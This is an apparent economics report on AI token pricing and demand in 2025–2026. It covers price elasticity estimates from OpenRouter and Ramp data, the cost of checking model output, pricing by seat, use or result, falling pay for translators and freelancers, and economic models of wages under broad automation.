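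The most likely explanation is that 1.11 understates how strongly customers eventually respond to a host's price. Many customers take weeks to notice a price change and test the new host. A host that is already full can't serve the customers a low price attracts, and one that raises its price when it is busy will seem to have customers who don't mind paying more. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, faster hosts had slightly lower sales, probably because heavy use was slowing the popular ones down. OpenRouter's software may also push the estimate up, because it chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software and not from customers.

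An elasticity of 1.11 for one host puts a tight limit on the market's elasticity. If the true figure for hosts is 3 or 5, the argument about the whole market is no longer convincing, because an elasticity of 5 would allow almost any value for the market. The estimates below one from Lisk and from Zhang and colleagues have the same problem, more severely.

Another way to look for market growth is to track total use after a new model is released. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025 as a fast, cheap model that was not among the most capable. Demirer and colleagues found that total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, while other popular models lost little use. This suggests new demand for cheap tokens. However, most other major releases that year did not visibly raise total use above its existing trend.

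### OpenRouter's discounts in July and August 2026

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened to use during the unusually large price changes of summer 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers got 50% off two of OpenAI's models, Luna and Terra. On 30 July OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, which brought the combined discounts to 90% and 60%. Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, stayed at full price until 17 August.

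OpenRouter compared average daily use during the discounts with the period from 8 to 26 July. The elasticity that would explain each increase is:

elasticity = log(growth in use) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest discount | 90% | 60% | none |
| Daily use, compared with before | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 | – |
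| Customers' spending, compared with before | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |

These figures assume the full discount on every day, but customers got only 50% off for the first three days. If use was the same every day, correcting for this puts spending on Luna at 2.3 times its earlier level and the elasticity at about 1.4. Use was probably lower in those first days, so the true values should lie between these and the full-discount figures. The correction makes little difference for Terra. Using Sol's growth to estimate what would have happened without the price cuts lowers Terra's elasticity to about 1.8 and barely changes Luna's.

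So customers spent more on both models. Whether OpenAI gained is less clear, because it produced nearly fourteen times as many Luna tokens for only 1.4 times the revenue. If OpenAI bore the whole discount, its revenue minus running costs rose only if serving a token cost less than about 3% of Luna's original price. With the higher estimate of spending, that limit is about 10%.

OpenRouter presented the increase as a case of the Jevons paradox, which it defines as requiring technology to make the use of a resource more efficient. A temporary discount doesn't do that, and the 20% to 30% efficiency gains OpenAI had measured were far smaller than the price cuts. Chip time spent on Luna must have risen, but mostly because the seller accepted less money per token, as in the third row of the earlier table.

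#### New demand or switching

Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Rival developers' share fell by 5.3 percentage points, and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But shares always add up to 100%, so a gain in one model's share lowers the others' combined share even if they lose no customers.

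Suppose customers used 100 units of tokens a day before the discounts, of which 0.7 went to Luna and Terra. The shares afterwards fit both of these cases:

| | Luna and Terra | All other models | Total | Luna and Terra's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.7 | 99.3 | 100 | 0.7% |
| After, if every extra token is switching | 7.8 | 92.2 | 100 | 7.8% |
| After, if every extra token is new demand | 8.4 | 99.3 | 107.7 | 7.8% |

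The token counts are more informative than the shares. OpenRouter reports that use of OpenAI's other models fell slightly and that use of rival models rose gently overall, though Anthropic's declined. This seems to favour new demand over switching, although rivals might have grown faster without the discounts. If use of all other models would otherwise have grown by an extra 8%, switching could account for the whole increase. That is plausible in a market growing this quickly. In May alone, the number of tokens passing through a similar service run by the cloud company Vercel grew 20%.

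Some of the new business may also have been existing work that moved to OpenRouter. A company that normally bought Luna from OpenAI could get an extra 50% off by sending its requests through OpenRouter. Its tokens would look like new demand on the platform, although it was doing the same work as before. Other customers may have run large jobs early, while the price was low.

The timing also complicates the comparison, because all three models went on sale on 9 July and the earlier period includes the weeks when customers were only starting to try them. Sol's steady use suggests that novelty alone doesn't explain the jump, but cheap models may catch on at a different pace from expensive ones. Sol's own use had been nearly flat for weeks before it got a 50% discount on 17 August, then jumped immediately, which is better evidence that price mattered.

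When the platform discount ended, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled. Average use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discounts, although a stable demand curve would predict a decrease. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the two models were still using them, and OpenRouter attributes most of the higher volume to a few very large users. Perhaps the discounts led those users to test the models and then move big workloads to them. In that case, an elasticity calculated from a three-week window combines the effects of adoption and price.

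### Business spending from May to October 2026

The best regular data on customers' total AI spending come from Ramp, which sees what tens of thousands of American businesses pay all their AI suppliers. A count of one model's tokens doesn't measure that total. Ramp's customers include an unusually large number of start-ups and technology companies.

In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens each month but spent about the same amount. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Phillips that this had never happened before in the data. The pattern nearly repeated in October. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that total AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. Token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These figures imply that businesses bought about 28% more tokens from the two companies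 in October than in September.

Dividing the growth in tokens by the fall in price, as for Luna, gives an elasticity of about 1.05 for October. This figure is not a measure of demand, because the calculation always gives a result close to one when spending is flat, whatever the reason. The average price also falls when customers use more cached input. In the earlier example of a company whose agents reread 22 million more tokens from the cache, tokens rose 2.1-fold and the average price halved, which would give an elasticity of 1.08 even though no individual price had changed.

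Token use would have increased even without price cuts, because models were improving and more companies were adopting them. If spending held steady only with the help of that growth, the extra use caused by the cuts probably brought in less revenue than sellers lost by charging lower prices. That suggests a market elasticity below one over a few months, in line with Demirer and colleagues' conclusion.

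#### Other reasons for the flat months

About 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that this group's median monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, a holiday month, from $7,976 to $7,205, and warned that the figures might change. By early November, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), Ramp had raised the July figure by 24% to $9,873, revised the August fall to 13% and put the September figure at $9,568. The July revision was larger than the August fall that Ramp was trying to measure. In October the group's spending reached about $10,200, above its July level.

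Anthropic's revenue followed a similar path, growing by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after growing by $6.8 billion in the second. SaaStr argues that price cuts explain more of this slowdown than the summer does. Its evidence is that spending dips by about 20% for two weeks at Christmas, or roughly 3% of a quarter's spending, while Anthropic fell short by 8%. But 3% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue is about $500 million, and the company put the effect of lower prices at about $600 million. On those numbers, a Christmas-sized summer dip would have reduced revenue by nearly as much as the price cuts, and the two together would still leave about $300 million of the shortfall unexplained.

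SaaStr also cites the lower cost of using Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic didn't release that model until 22 September, so it can't explain a slowdown that began in August.

#### Rising spending on Vercel

Vercel's gateway, which passes customers' requests to many different models, shows almost the opposite pattern earlier in the year. Vercel (2026) reports that its customers used 20% more tokens in May than in April and spent 43% more, so they paid almost 20% more per token. OpenAI had just doubled the price of its leading model, and Google had tripled the price of its Flash line.

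The best explanation for these figures is that demand was rising so quickly that customers bought more tokens even though prices went up, rather than that higher prices led them to buy more. Demand was probably still growing this way in August, when the growth masked part of the revenue that sellers lost because of lower prices.

The two sets of figures are consistent because one was collected before the big price cuts and the other after. By the autumn, Vercel's customers were paying 43% of April's cost per token, so they had to use 2.3 times as many tokens to spend as much as they did in April. At May's growth rate, token use would take a little under five months to rise that much.

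### Why the full response takes longer

Many companies set an AI budget for the year. A company that always spends its whole budget has an elasticity of exactly one. When tokens cost half as much, it buys twice as many, and its suppliers earn the same. Its spending can rise only when managers agree to a larger budget, and they usually want evidence that the last one paid off. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* describes how Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, then said it was hard to connect the rising Claude bill with better products for customers. After an experience like that, a company may use a price cut to spend less.

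Subscriptions delay the response further. When OpenAI lowered the prices of Luna and Terra, it also reduced how much their use counted against the limits on paid plans. Subscribers could then do more work for the same monthly fee. Any extra use raises OpenAI's token count but brings in no extra money until someone buys a bigger plan or a new customer signs up.

#### New uses

Lower prices can eventually make AI worth using for work that didn't justify the cost before. Customer support may be an example. In Ramp's data, support teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks they may be running chatbots, which answer many simple questions and can rely on fast, cheap models. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of spending, but their spending had fallen since the summer even though they were using more tokens.

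Ramp began publishing spending by department only in November, and a jump this large could come from a few big customers. If the jump is real, it suggests that demand for coding tokens was responding weakly to price just as a new market was opening elsewhere. The new market is less profitable per token, so it would have to grow very large to offset a lasting fall in engineers' spending.

#### Longer agent runs

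Cheaper tokens also make it affordable to let an agent work longer, try several approaches or check its own results, all of which use more tokens per task. Because agents don't need an employee to type each request, they could in principle run all night and all weekend, and demand could grow far beyond what people can ask for during working hours.

So far, Ramp's data show little sign of agents working continuously. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) finds that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked around the clock every day, that share would be about 14%. The 6.3% figure is close to Sunday's share of ordinary company card payments, which is 6.5%. This is hard to reconcile with SaaStr's description of the biggest customers as companies whose agents never stop running.

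Companies probably used more tokens on Sundays even though the share fell, because total use probably grew by more than the 56% needed to offset the decline. Agents can also work for hours on a weekday after an employee starts them. But the growth in tokens still seems to depend on people being at work to give agents tasks and review the results. Their time limits how many more tokens a company can put to use, however cheap tokens become.

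#### Moves to better models

Customers can also respond to a price cut by switching to a better model. Suppose a team spends $10,000 a month on 5 billion tokens at $2 per million. If the price halves, it could buy 10 billion for the same money. Instead it moves to a new, better model at $4 per million and buys 2.5 billion. Its spending hasn't changed, but it uses half as many tokens, so anyone who measured its demand in tokens would conclude that lower prices reduce use.

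In 2026, buyers switched both to cheaper models and to more advanced ones. In the summer, some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff, and Kharazian described the uptake of Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 as mediocre. In October, the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%. Customers seem to spend some of their savings from routine work on better models for difficult work, and keep the rest.

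Over longer periods, spending has grown much more than any short-run estimate would predict. Average monthly spending on tokens by businesses on Ramp was 13 times as high in January 2026 as in January 2025. Demirer and colleagues quote an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on AI through APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. The average price per token on OpenRouter hardly changed that year, so a lower average price can't be the cause.

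Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If that fall had caused the entire 13-fold increase in spending, the elasticity would be between 2.1 and 2.6, far above one, the threshold for a Jevons effect. But much of the new spending went on coding agents, which could do work in January 2026 that no model could do at any price a year earlier. Demand for these new abilities would have grown even if old abilities had stayed expensive. The long-run elasticity is therefore lower than this calculation suggests, and could be above or below one.

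## From the price of tokens to the price of finished work

A business buys tokens to get something it can use, such as a translated contract, a working program or a resolved complaint. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, call this derived demand. People have an agent compile price lists for gas grills because they want a good grill, not because they enjoy watching it work. Producing finished work takes both tokens and people's time to check it, and that time often costs much more than the tokens.

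### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose an insurer has a model draft replies to complaints. Each draft uses 50 cents of inference, an employee spends $10 worth of time checking it, and 80% of the drafts are good enough to send. The insurer discards the others and tries again, so it needs an average of 1.25 drafts for each reply it sends:

cost per accepted result = (inference + checking) ÷ success rate

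That comes to $13.13. A 90% fall in token prices would reduce the cost only to $12.56, a saving of 4%, and even free tokens would leave it at $12.50. A better model or cheaper checking can reduce the cost much more.

| Case | Inference per draft | Checking per draft | Success rate | Cost per accepted reply | The same after a 90% cut in token prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.50 | $10 | 80% | $13.13 | $12.56 |
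| Better model, same price | $0.50 | $10 | 95% | $11.05 | $10.58 |
| Better model, three times the price | $1.50 | $10 | 95% | $12.11 | $10.68 |
| Automatic checking | $0.50 | $1 | 80% | $1.88 | $1.31 |
| Better model, same price, and automatic checking | $0.50 | $1 | 95% | $1.58 | $1.11 |

The better model saves the insurer money even at three times the price, because employees spend less time on drafts that fail. The insurer could pay up to $2.47 per draft, almost five times the old price, before the old model became the better choice. If checking costs only $1, that limit drops to 78 cents. Expensive checking therefore helps sellers of the best models, whose customers become more sensitive to price as checking gets cheaper.

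Checking also makes demand for tokens less sensitive to their price. If each reply always takes the same number of tokens and its price follows its cost, the elasticity of demand for tokens is the elasticity of demand for replies multiplied by the tokens' share of the cost. In the starting case that share is about 5%, so an elasticity of 2 for replies gives only about 0.1 for tokens. With automatic checking, tokens are a third of the cost and the elasticity rises to about 0.7. This calculation ignores that cheaper tokens can also lead customers to use more of them per reply, but it offers one reason why businesses didn't spend more on tokens after the price cuts of summer 2026.

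*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) measured cost per correct answer for models released up to early 2025, excluding the cost of checking. It assumed that buyers could hire a human expert for any problem that a model couldn't solve more cheaply. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama 3.1 8B. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, buyers with access to the expert spent an average of $15.33 per problem using Llama but only $2.03 using o3-mini, even though o3-mini cost more per token. Nearly all of the $15.33 must have gone to the expert.

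The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, a model that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again, and the buyer pays to check each attempt. Erol and colleagues also found that having a model answer several times and take a vote, or revise its own answer, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens.

### When buyers stop checking

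The insurer could also send every draft unchecked and accept the consequences:

cost without checking = inference + share of drafts that are wrong × damage from a wrong one

With a success rate of 80%, checking is worthwhile if a bad reply does more than about $63 of damage; at 99%, the threshold rises to about $1,000. As models improve, buyers will first stop checking work where mistakes do little damage, and tokens will then make up nearly all of the cost of that work.

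*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will often automate more than they should. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result can rise because experts are scarce and some mistakes take a long time to show up. The paper argues that companies under pressure to automate will skip verification and let hidden risks build up. It also suggests that chatbots and image generators caught on early because users can judge their output at a glance.

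In hospitals, law firms and banks, a check may recur hundreds or thousands of times a day. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) explains why these organisations can't outsource the checking at a fixed price. The models fail unpredictably, and nobody can fully specify in advance what an adequate check is, so the organisation knows only that it may be liable if it checks too little.

### What limits the price a buyer will pay

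A buyer will pay no more for a result than the cheapest alternative costs. That could be a person, ordinary software or another model. If there is no alternative, the limit is whatever the buyer gains from having the task done. After allowing for checks and failures, the most a buyer would pay for inference is:

highest price per attempt = cost of the best alternative × success rate − checking

Suppose answering a complaint is worth $40 to the insurer and a new model gets 95% of drafts right. The table gives the most the insurer would pay for each draft, depending on what else is available.

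| Best alternative | Cost or lost gain per reply | Most the insurer would pay per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the complaint unanswered | $40.00 | $28.00 |
| Hire a freelance writer | $25.00 | $13.75 |
| Hire a freelancer who has cut prices by using AI | $15.00 | $4.25 |
| Use the existing model | $13.13 | $2.47 |

The reply is worth $40 in every row. A seller with no rivals could charge a price based on that value, but a rival model limits the price to a small fraction of it. Standard replies from an ordinary computer program would have the same effect if they satisfied the customers.

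People can charge thousands of times what the tokens for the same task cost. According to Publishers Weekly, a 2022 Authors Guild survey found that literary translators earned an average of 13 cents a word, or $130 for 1,000 words. If the translation is as long as the original, translating 1,000 words takes about 6 cents' worth of tokens with Claude Fable 5.2 and less than a tenth of a cent's worth with GPT-6 Luna. Literary translation is hard for a machine, so the products aren't equal. But even where a model's work is as good as a person's, Anthropic can't charge close to $130 while other companies sell the same result for pennies.

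The same limit applies to engineers. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted an engineer earning $500,000 to use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. An engineer's productivity might justify that bill if there were only one model, but companies had several to choose from and looked for cheaper ways to get the same help. Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude Code.

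### Prices by type of work on OpenRouter

Demirer and colleagues calculated the average price OpenRouter customers paid for input tokens in different kinds of work between 7 November and 6 December 2025. Customers paid $1.40 per million tokens for search optimisation, which helps web pages rank higher in search results, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The researchers interpret the gaps as differences in how much customers will pay for a more capable model.

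These prices are a poor guide to the value of the work. If a lawyer has a model read 100,000 tokens of contracts, the input costs 1.6 cents at the legal average and 14 cents at the search-optimisation average. Both are trivial next to the cost of an hour of the lawyer's time. Legal customers were among the quickest to adopt new models, so they seem to care about capability. Their average price may be low because they process documents in bulk, or because they have found that a cheap model reads contracts well enough. A few large customers could also skew the average in such a small category.

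Translation customers used the least capable models, with an average Intelligence Index score of 0.32, compared with 0.51 for programming. A cheap model is often good enough for translation and many companies sell one, so an important translation costs no more per token than a trivial one. Across all types of work, nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Most customers paid for only as much capability as they needed.

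### How competition passes savings on

Companies that use AI to produce finished work also compete with each other. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a document and pays a translator $62, for a gross margin of 38%. It then starts using machine drafts and pays the translator $31 to correct them. If no other agency does this, it can keep charging $100 and raise its gross profit from $38 to $69, less a few cents for tokens. Once its rivals do the same, they undercut each other until the price is about $50 and the margin is back to 38%, so customers benefit from the saving.

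European agencies seem to have had a similar experience. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), agencies and freelancers reported that prices had been falling since 2023. Half of the agencies lost revenue in 2024, by an average of 19%. Yet their gross margins on translation stayed at 38%, which suggests that costs fell roughly in line with prices and that clients got the benefit. The survey relies on self-reports, mostly from small companies, so it is weaker evidence than audited accounts.

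Customers can get a lower price without using AI themselves. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One, who works in search optimisation and marketing, described clients who offered less, saying they could do the job with AI too. Another said an informal rule in their circle had kept the price of a logo at $5 or more, but designers were now charging $1 to $3. That freelancer blamed inexperienced designers first, and then AI and template services such as Canva.

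Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each uses AI to work faster and stay competitive, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, clients treat the time saved as a reason to pay less. Only three of the 30 spoke directly about pressure on prices, so the interviews illustrate how this happens but not how common it is.

### Prices and earnings since ChatGPT

Larger studies mostly measure the number of jobs or workers' earnings, since few records track the price of the same job over time. The table starts with results from *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review. The job-post figures come from a study that Hasan cites, and the translation figure comes from the Online Labour Index, as quoted in the FT's *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

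| Work | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance writing | Jobs per month after ChatGPT's release | −2% |
| Freelance writing | Monthly earnings after ChatGPT's release | −5% |
| Freelance web development | Tasks completed and average earnings after ChatGPT's release | both rose |
| Writing and coding that AI can easily automate | New job posts within eight months, relative to manual work | −21% |
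| Image creation | New job posts after image generators arrived, relative to manual work | −17% |
| Translation | New projects on large online marketplaces over two years | almost −50% |

The two writing figures imply that earnings per job fell by about 3%, although the jobs may also have changed. Illustrators lost work and income after image generators arrived, and according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a strong reputation for quality didn't protect them. Most of these studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, when models were far weaker than those of 2026, so they probably understate today's effect.

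The results for software appear to conflict, since web developers earned more while posts for simple coding jobs fell. Workers' experience may explain the difference. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes research in which demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning but fell for novices. One of Hasan's interviewees had noticed clients building 60% to 70% of a program with AI, getting stuck, and hiring a fairly senior developer to finish it. Those clients buy less human work than before, but they still pay people to do the hardest part.

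Translation has the clearest price data. One subtitler told the FT that a large agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation from scratch, then cut the rate to $1.50 when it had subtitlers correct machine drafts instead. The subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported per-word rate cuts of about 50%. In China, written translation that sold for 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017 now typically sells for 150 to 200 yuan or less, according to four translators in 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026).

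Generative AI isn't the only cause of the decline in demand for human translators, which had already begun when large language models sped it up. The Chinese market also lost business during the pandemic and as foreign companies withdrew. In the United States, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found lower employment of translators where more people used it.

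Revenue is also moving to companies that industry statistics may not count. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊文扬, 2026) reports that the output of China's translation industry shrank in 2025, but that the official figure excludes technology companies selling AI translation. Machines alone now complete nearly 30% of translation jobs there, and people correct a machine draft in about 40%.

### What keeps its price

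When anyone can generate a passable logo or translation, the price of one more falls towards the cost of the tokens used to make it. Buyers will still pay for what cheap tokens don't make more plentiful. In 虎嗅网's article, the owner of a medical translation agency charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for interpreting, while the price of ordinary written translation has collapsed. Her clients pay for expert knowledge, confidentiality and someone who can handle a live meeting. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* similarly explains that prices are higher in law and medicine because a mistake can cost far more than the translation.

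The price of checking holds up only when few people can do it and the buyer cares about the result. The translators in the FT's article now work as checkers and earn less than before. One of them, Mark Rawson, says a thorough check is two or three times as hard as translating and pays half as much. But a client who can't tell a careful check from a quick one has little reason to pay more for the careful one. Many experienced translators refuse the work, less skilled people take it, and some companies have dropped the human check.

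Liability is more durable. A client can sue an engineer or accountant who signs off bad work, so the signature has value even if a machine did most of the calculation. Better models could lower the price of that guarantee, which depends on how often the work is wrong and how much an error costs. Reputation has similar value for buyers who can't judge quality until later. Exclusive data can also support a price, because a rival with the same model can't produce the same analysis without a hospital's records or a retailer's sales history.

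Cheap output makes people's attention scarcer. Shahidi and colleagues note that many employers receive several times as many job applications as a few years ago, now that applying takes so little effort. Each polished application therefore counts for less. Anyone who can get an employer to look at a particular candidate, such as a trusted recruiter, can sell something that a model can't produce in bulk. So can a website with a loyal audience when the internet is full of machine-written articles.

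### Charging by seat, by use or by result

Sellers of AI products charge in three main ways, which differ in who pays when the product fails or a customer uses it heavily.

Per-seat pricing charges a fixed fee for each person with access. The buyer knows the bill in advance, and the seller bears the cost of heavy users. It suits tools that help employees but not tools that replace them, because the seller's revenue falls as the customer's staff shrinks. If AI lets a support team shrink from ten people to five, the seller loses half its revenue from that team.

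Under usage-based pricing, customers pay for the tokens, conversations or actions they use. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, so the buyer paid even when the agent didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges both per seat and by usage.

When a seller charges by result, the customer pays only for success. Intercom, a customer-service company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Suppose a similar agent uses 30 cents of inference per conversation. If it resolves 60% of them, each resolution costs the seller 50 cents and leaves 49 cents for everything else. If it resolves only 30%, each resolution costs $1.00 and the seller loses money. The seller therefore has a strong reason to improve the agent, and the customer doesn't need to know what a token costs.

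If token prices fell by 90%, the seller's inference cost per resolution would drop from 50 cents to 5 cents, but the customer would still pay 99 cents until a rival offered less. Falling token prices can therefore raise software companies' profits for a while before lowering the price of finished work.

Charging by result is difficult because the buyer and seller must agree on what counts as a result. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, though some who leave may have given up. An error in a legal opinion or a piece of software might not surface for years, and the two sides would have to agree on a test that nobody can fully specify. Charging by result works best for small, frequent tasks whose outcome both sides can see quickly.

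### What users gain beyond the price

Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. At 13 cents a word, human translators would charge $130 billion for a month's work. Direct sales of machine translation, excluding general AI subscriptions, were only about $1.4 billion in all of 2025. The value to users lies somewhere between what they paid and what humans would have charged. The human price greatly overstates that value because most of those words would have gone untranslated without a free service, while sales leave out almost all of it because most users pay nothing.

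Researchers can estimate consumer surplus directly by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without a product. In online experiments published in 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked American adults to choose between keeping generative AI and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. By varying the payment, they found that users valued a month's access at $98 on average. For about 82 million users over 12 months, that comes to roughly $97 billion in consumer surplus for 2024.

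People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimate may be too high. It also measures the loss of all generative AI at once. Someone who would need $98 to give up every chatbot might need almost nothing to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, so the result doesn't show that any single company could charge $98. On the other hand, the estimate omits most of the gains to businesses and their customers.

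Another method values the time that AI saves. In a survey from late 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that American workers who used generative AI reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is worth around $280 a month. This figure doesn't subtract the price of the tool, and it relies on workers' own estimates. The employer also may not benefit, because it gains only if workers use the saved time productively or it pays for fewer hours.

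### Why many companies saved less than they expected

In mid-2026, the consulting firm Bain published a survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Forty percent of the companies reported cost savings below 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far.

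The figure is less negative than Bain's conclusion, because the other 60% may have saved 10% or more. A company may also use AI to sell more or do better work, neither of which appears as a cost saving. Some disappointments had simpler causes. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

Given the cost of checking, small savings are to be expected. If the insurer's employees used to answer each complaint for $15, using the model at $13.13 saves 12.5%. At a success rate of 70%, the cost per accepted reply is $15 and the saving disappears. A 90% cut in token prices would then save only 64 cents per reply, or about 4%. The insurer would gain far more from a model whose replies needed less careful checking.

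## Prices if machines can do most work

The insurer saves little because people still check the replies. If machines could do the checking too, along with most other work, the price of an hour of machine time would affect the price of almost everything, including human labour. Economists have modelled such an economy, and their predictions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how fast the supply of machines can grow and how much work only people can do.

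### A $3 machine that does the work of ten people

Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour to supply and does the work of ten people who each earn $40 an hour. If there is only one such machine, employers will bid up to about $400 an hour for it. If anyone can add more machines at the same cost, competing owners will undercut each other until the price is close to $3 an hour. Employers will then pay a person at most about 30 cents an hour for the same work, because a person produces a tenth as much as the machine.

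Between these extremes, the price depends on the number of machines and on how quickly useful work runs out. Suppose 1,000 people do this work and continue whatever it pays. If one machine-hour counts as ten hours of work, an employer will pay this much for another hour:

value of an hour's work = $40 × (1,000 ÷ total hours of work)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The machine earns ten times that amount.

| Number of machines | Hourly price if elasticity is 0.5 | If elasticity is 1 | If elasticity is 2 |
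|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $392 | $396 | $398 |
| 100 | $100 | $200 | $283 |
| 1,000 | $3.31 | $36 | $121 |
| Machines needed to bring the price to $3 | 1,055 | 13,233 | 1.8 million |

With an elasticity of 0.5, useful work runs out quickly, and about one machine per worker is enough to bring the price down to cost. With an elasticity of 2, employers keep finding new uses for machines, and it takes nearly 1,800 per worker. If the number of machines started at 100 and doubled every year, the price would reach $3 after about three and a half years with the lower elasticity and 14 years with the higher one.

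### When supply keeps up with demand

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which people can build machines as fast as they want them:

output = technology × labour^α × other capital^β × ordinary computers^γ

Labour is the number of people plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first these machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. Meanwhile, ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once intelligent machines are cheap enough, investors build them until a machine and a person earn the same. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

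Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. At that rate, a $40 wage falls to 30 cents in about 14 years. Annual growth in world output rises from 4.3% to 45%, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People's incomes can still rise quickly if they own a constant share of the machines and other capital, but people who have only their labour to sell lose out.

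These results depend on machines being available immediately, in any number, at the current price, which was not true of AI chips in 2026.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that the stock of machines grows only as fast as people save and invest. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation moves up the ranking over time. The tasks are complements, so a large amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

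In this model, people earn more than machines as long as:

share of tasks that machines can do < machines ÷ (machines + workers)

In this model, one unit of machinery does as much as one worker on any task it can do. The simulations start with 4.6 units per worker, which puts the threshold at 82% of tasks. People are scarce in the tasks that only they can do until machines can do more than that share. The remaining tasks then can't employ everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and everyone's pay falls to what a unit of machinery earns. Wages can therefore collapse while nearly a fifth of tasks still need people. Investment raises the threshold, which reaches 91% with ten units of machinery per worker.

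| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves many harder tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

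With the paper's starting values, full automation reduces wages by about 64%, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines instead take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow fastest in the long run when that share is 9%, and stop growing only if it exceeds 18%. Korinek and Suh chose several of these values for illustration, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

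Korinek and Suh also model how the price of the ten-worker machine could fall from $400 to $3. After a burst of automation, computing is scarce and earns as much as the labour it replaces. Investors then put all their money into computing until it earns no more than other kinds of capital. Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment may take a long time.

### What a wage of 30 cents could buy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. He assumes that computing capacity grows without limit and that, with enough of it, machines can do any job. In the long run, people who do the same work as machines earn:

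wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

This rule gives the 30 cents in the example. But Restrepo measures the price of computing in goods, and that price settles above zero. By then, machines do all the work that growth depends on, so each extra machine adds as much output as the last. Goods also become cheap if machines make nearly everything. If their prices fell by 99.5%, 30 cents would buy what $60 buys today.

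Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than in an economy without AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they produced before and earn more than the market paid them. He notes that the argument fails if production also needs a scarce resource such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

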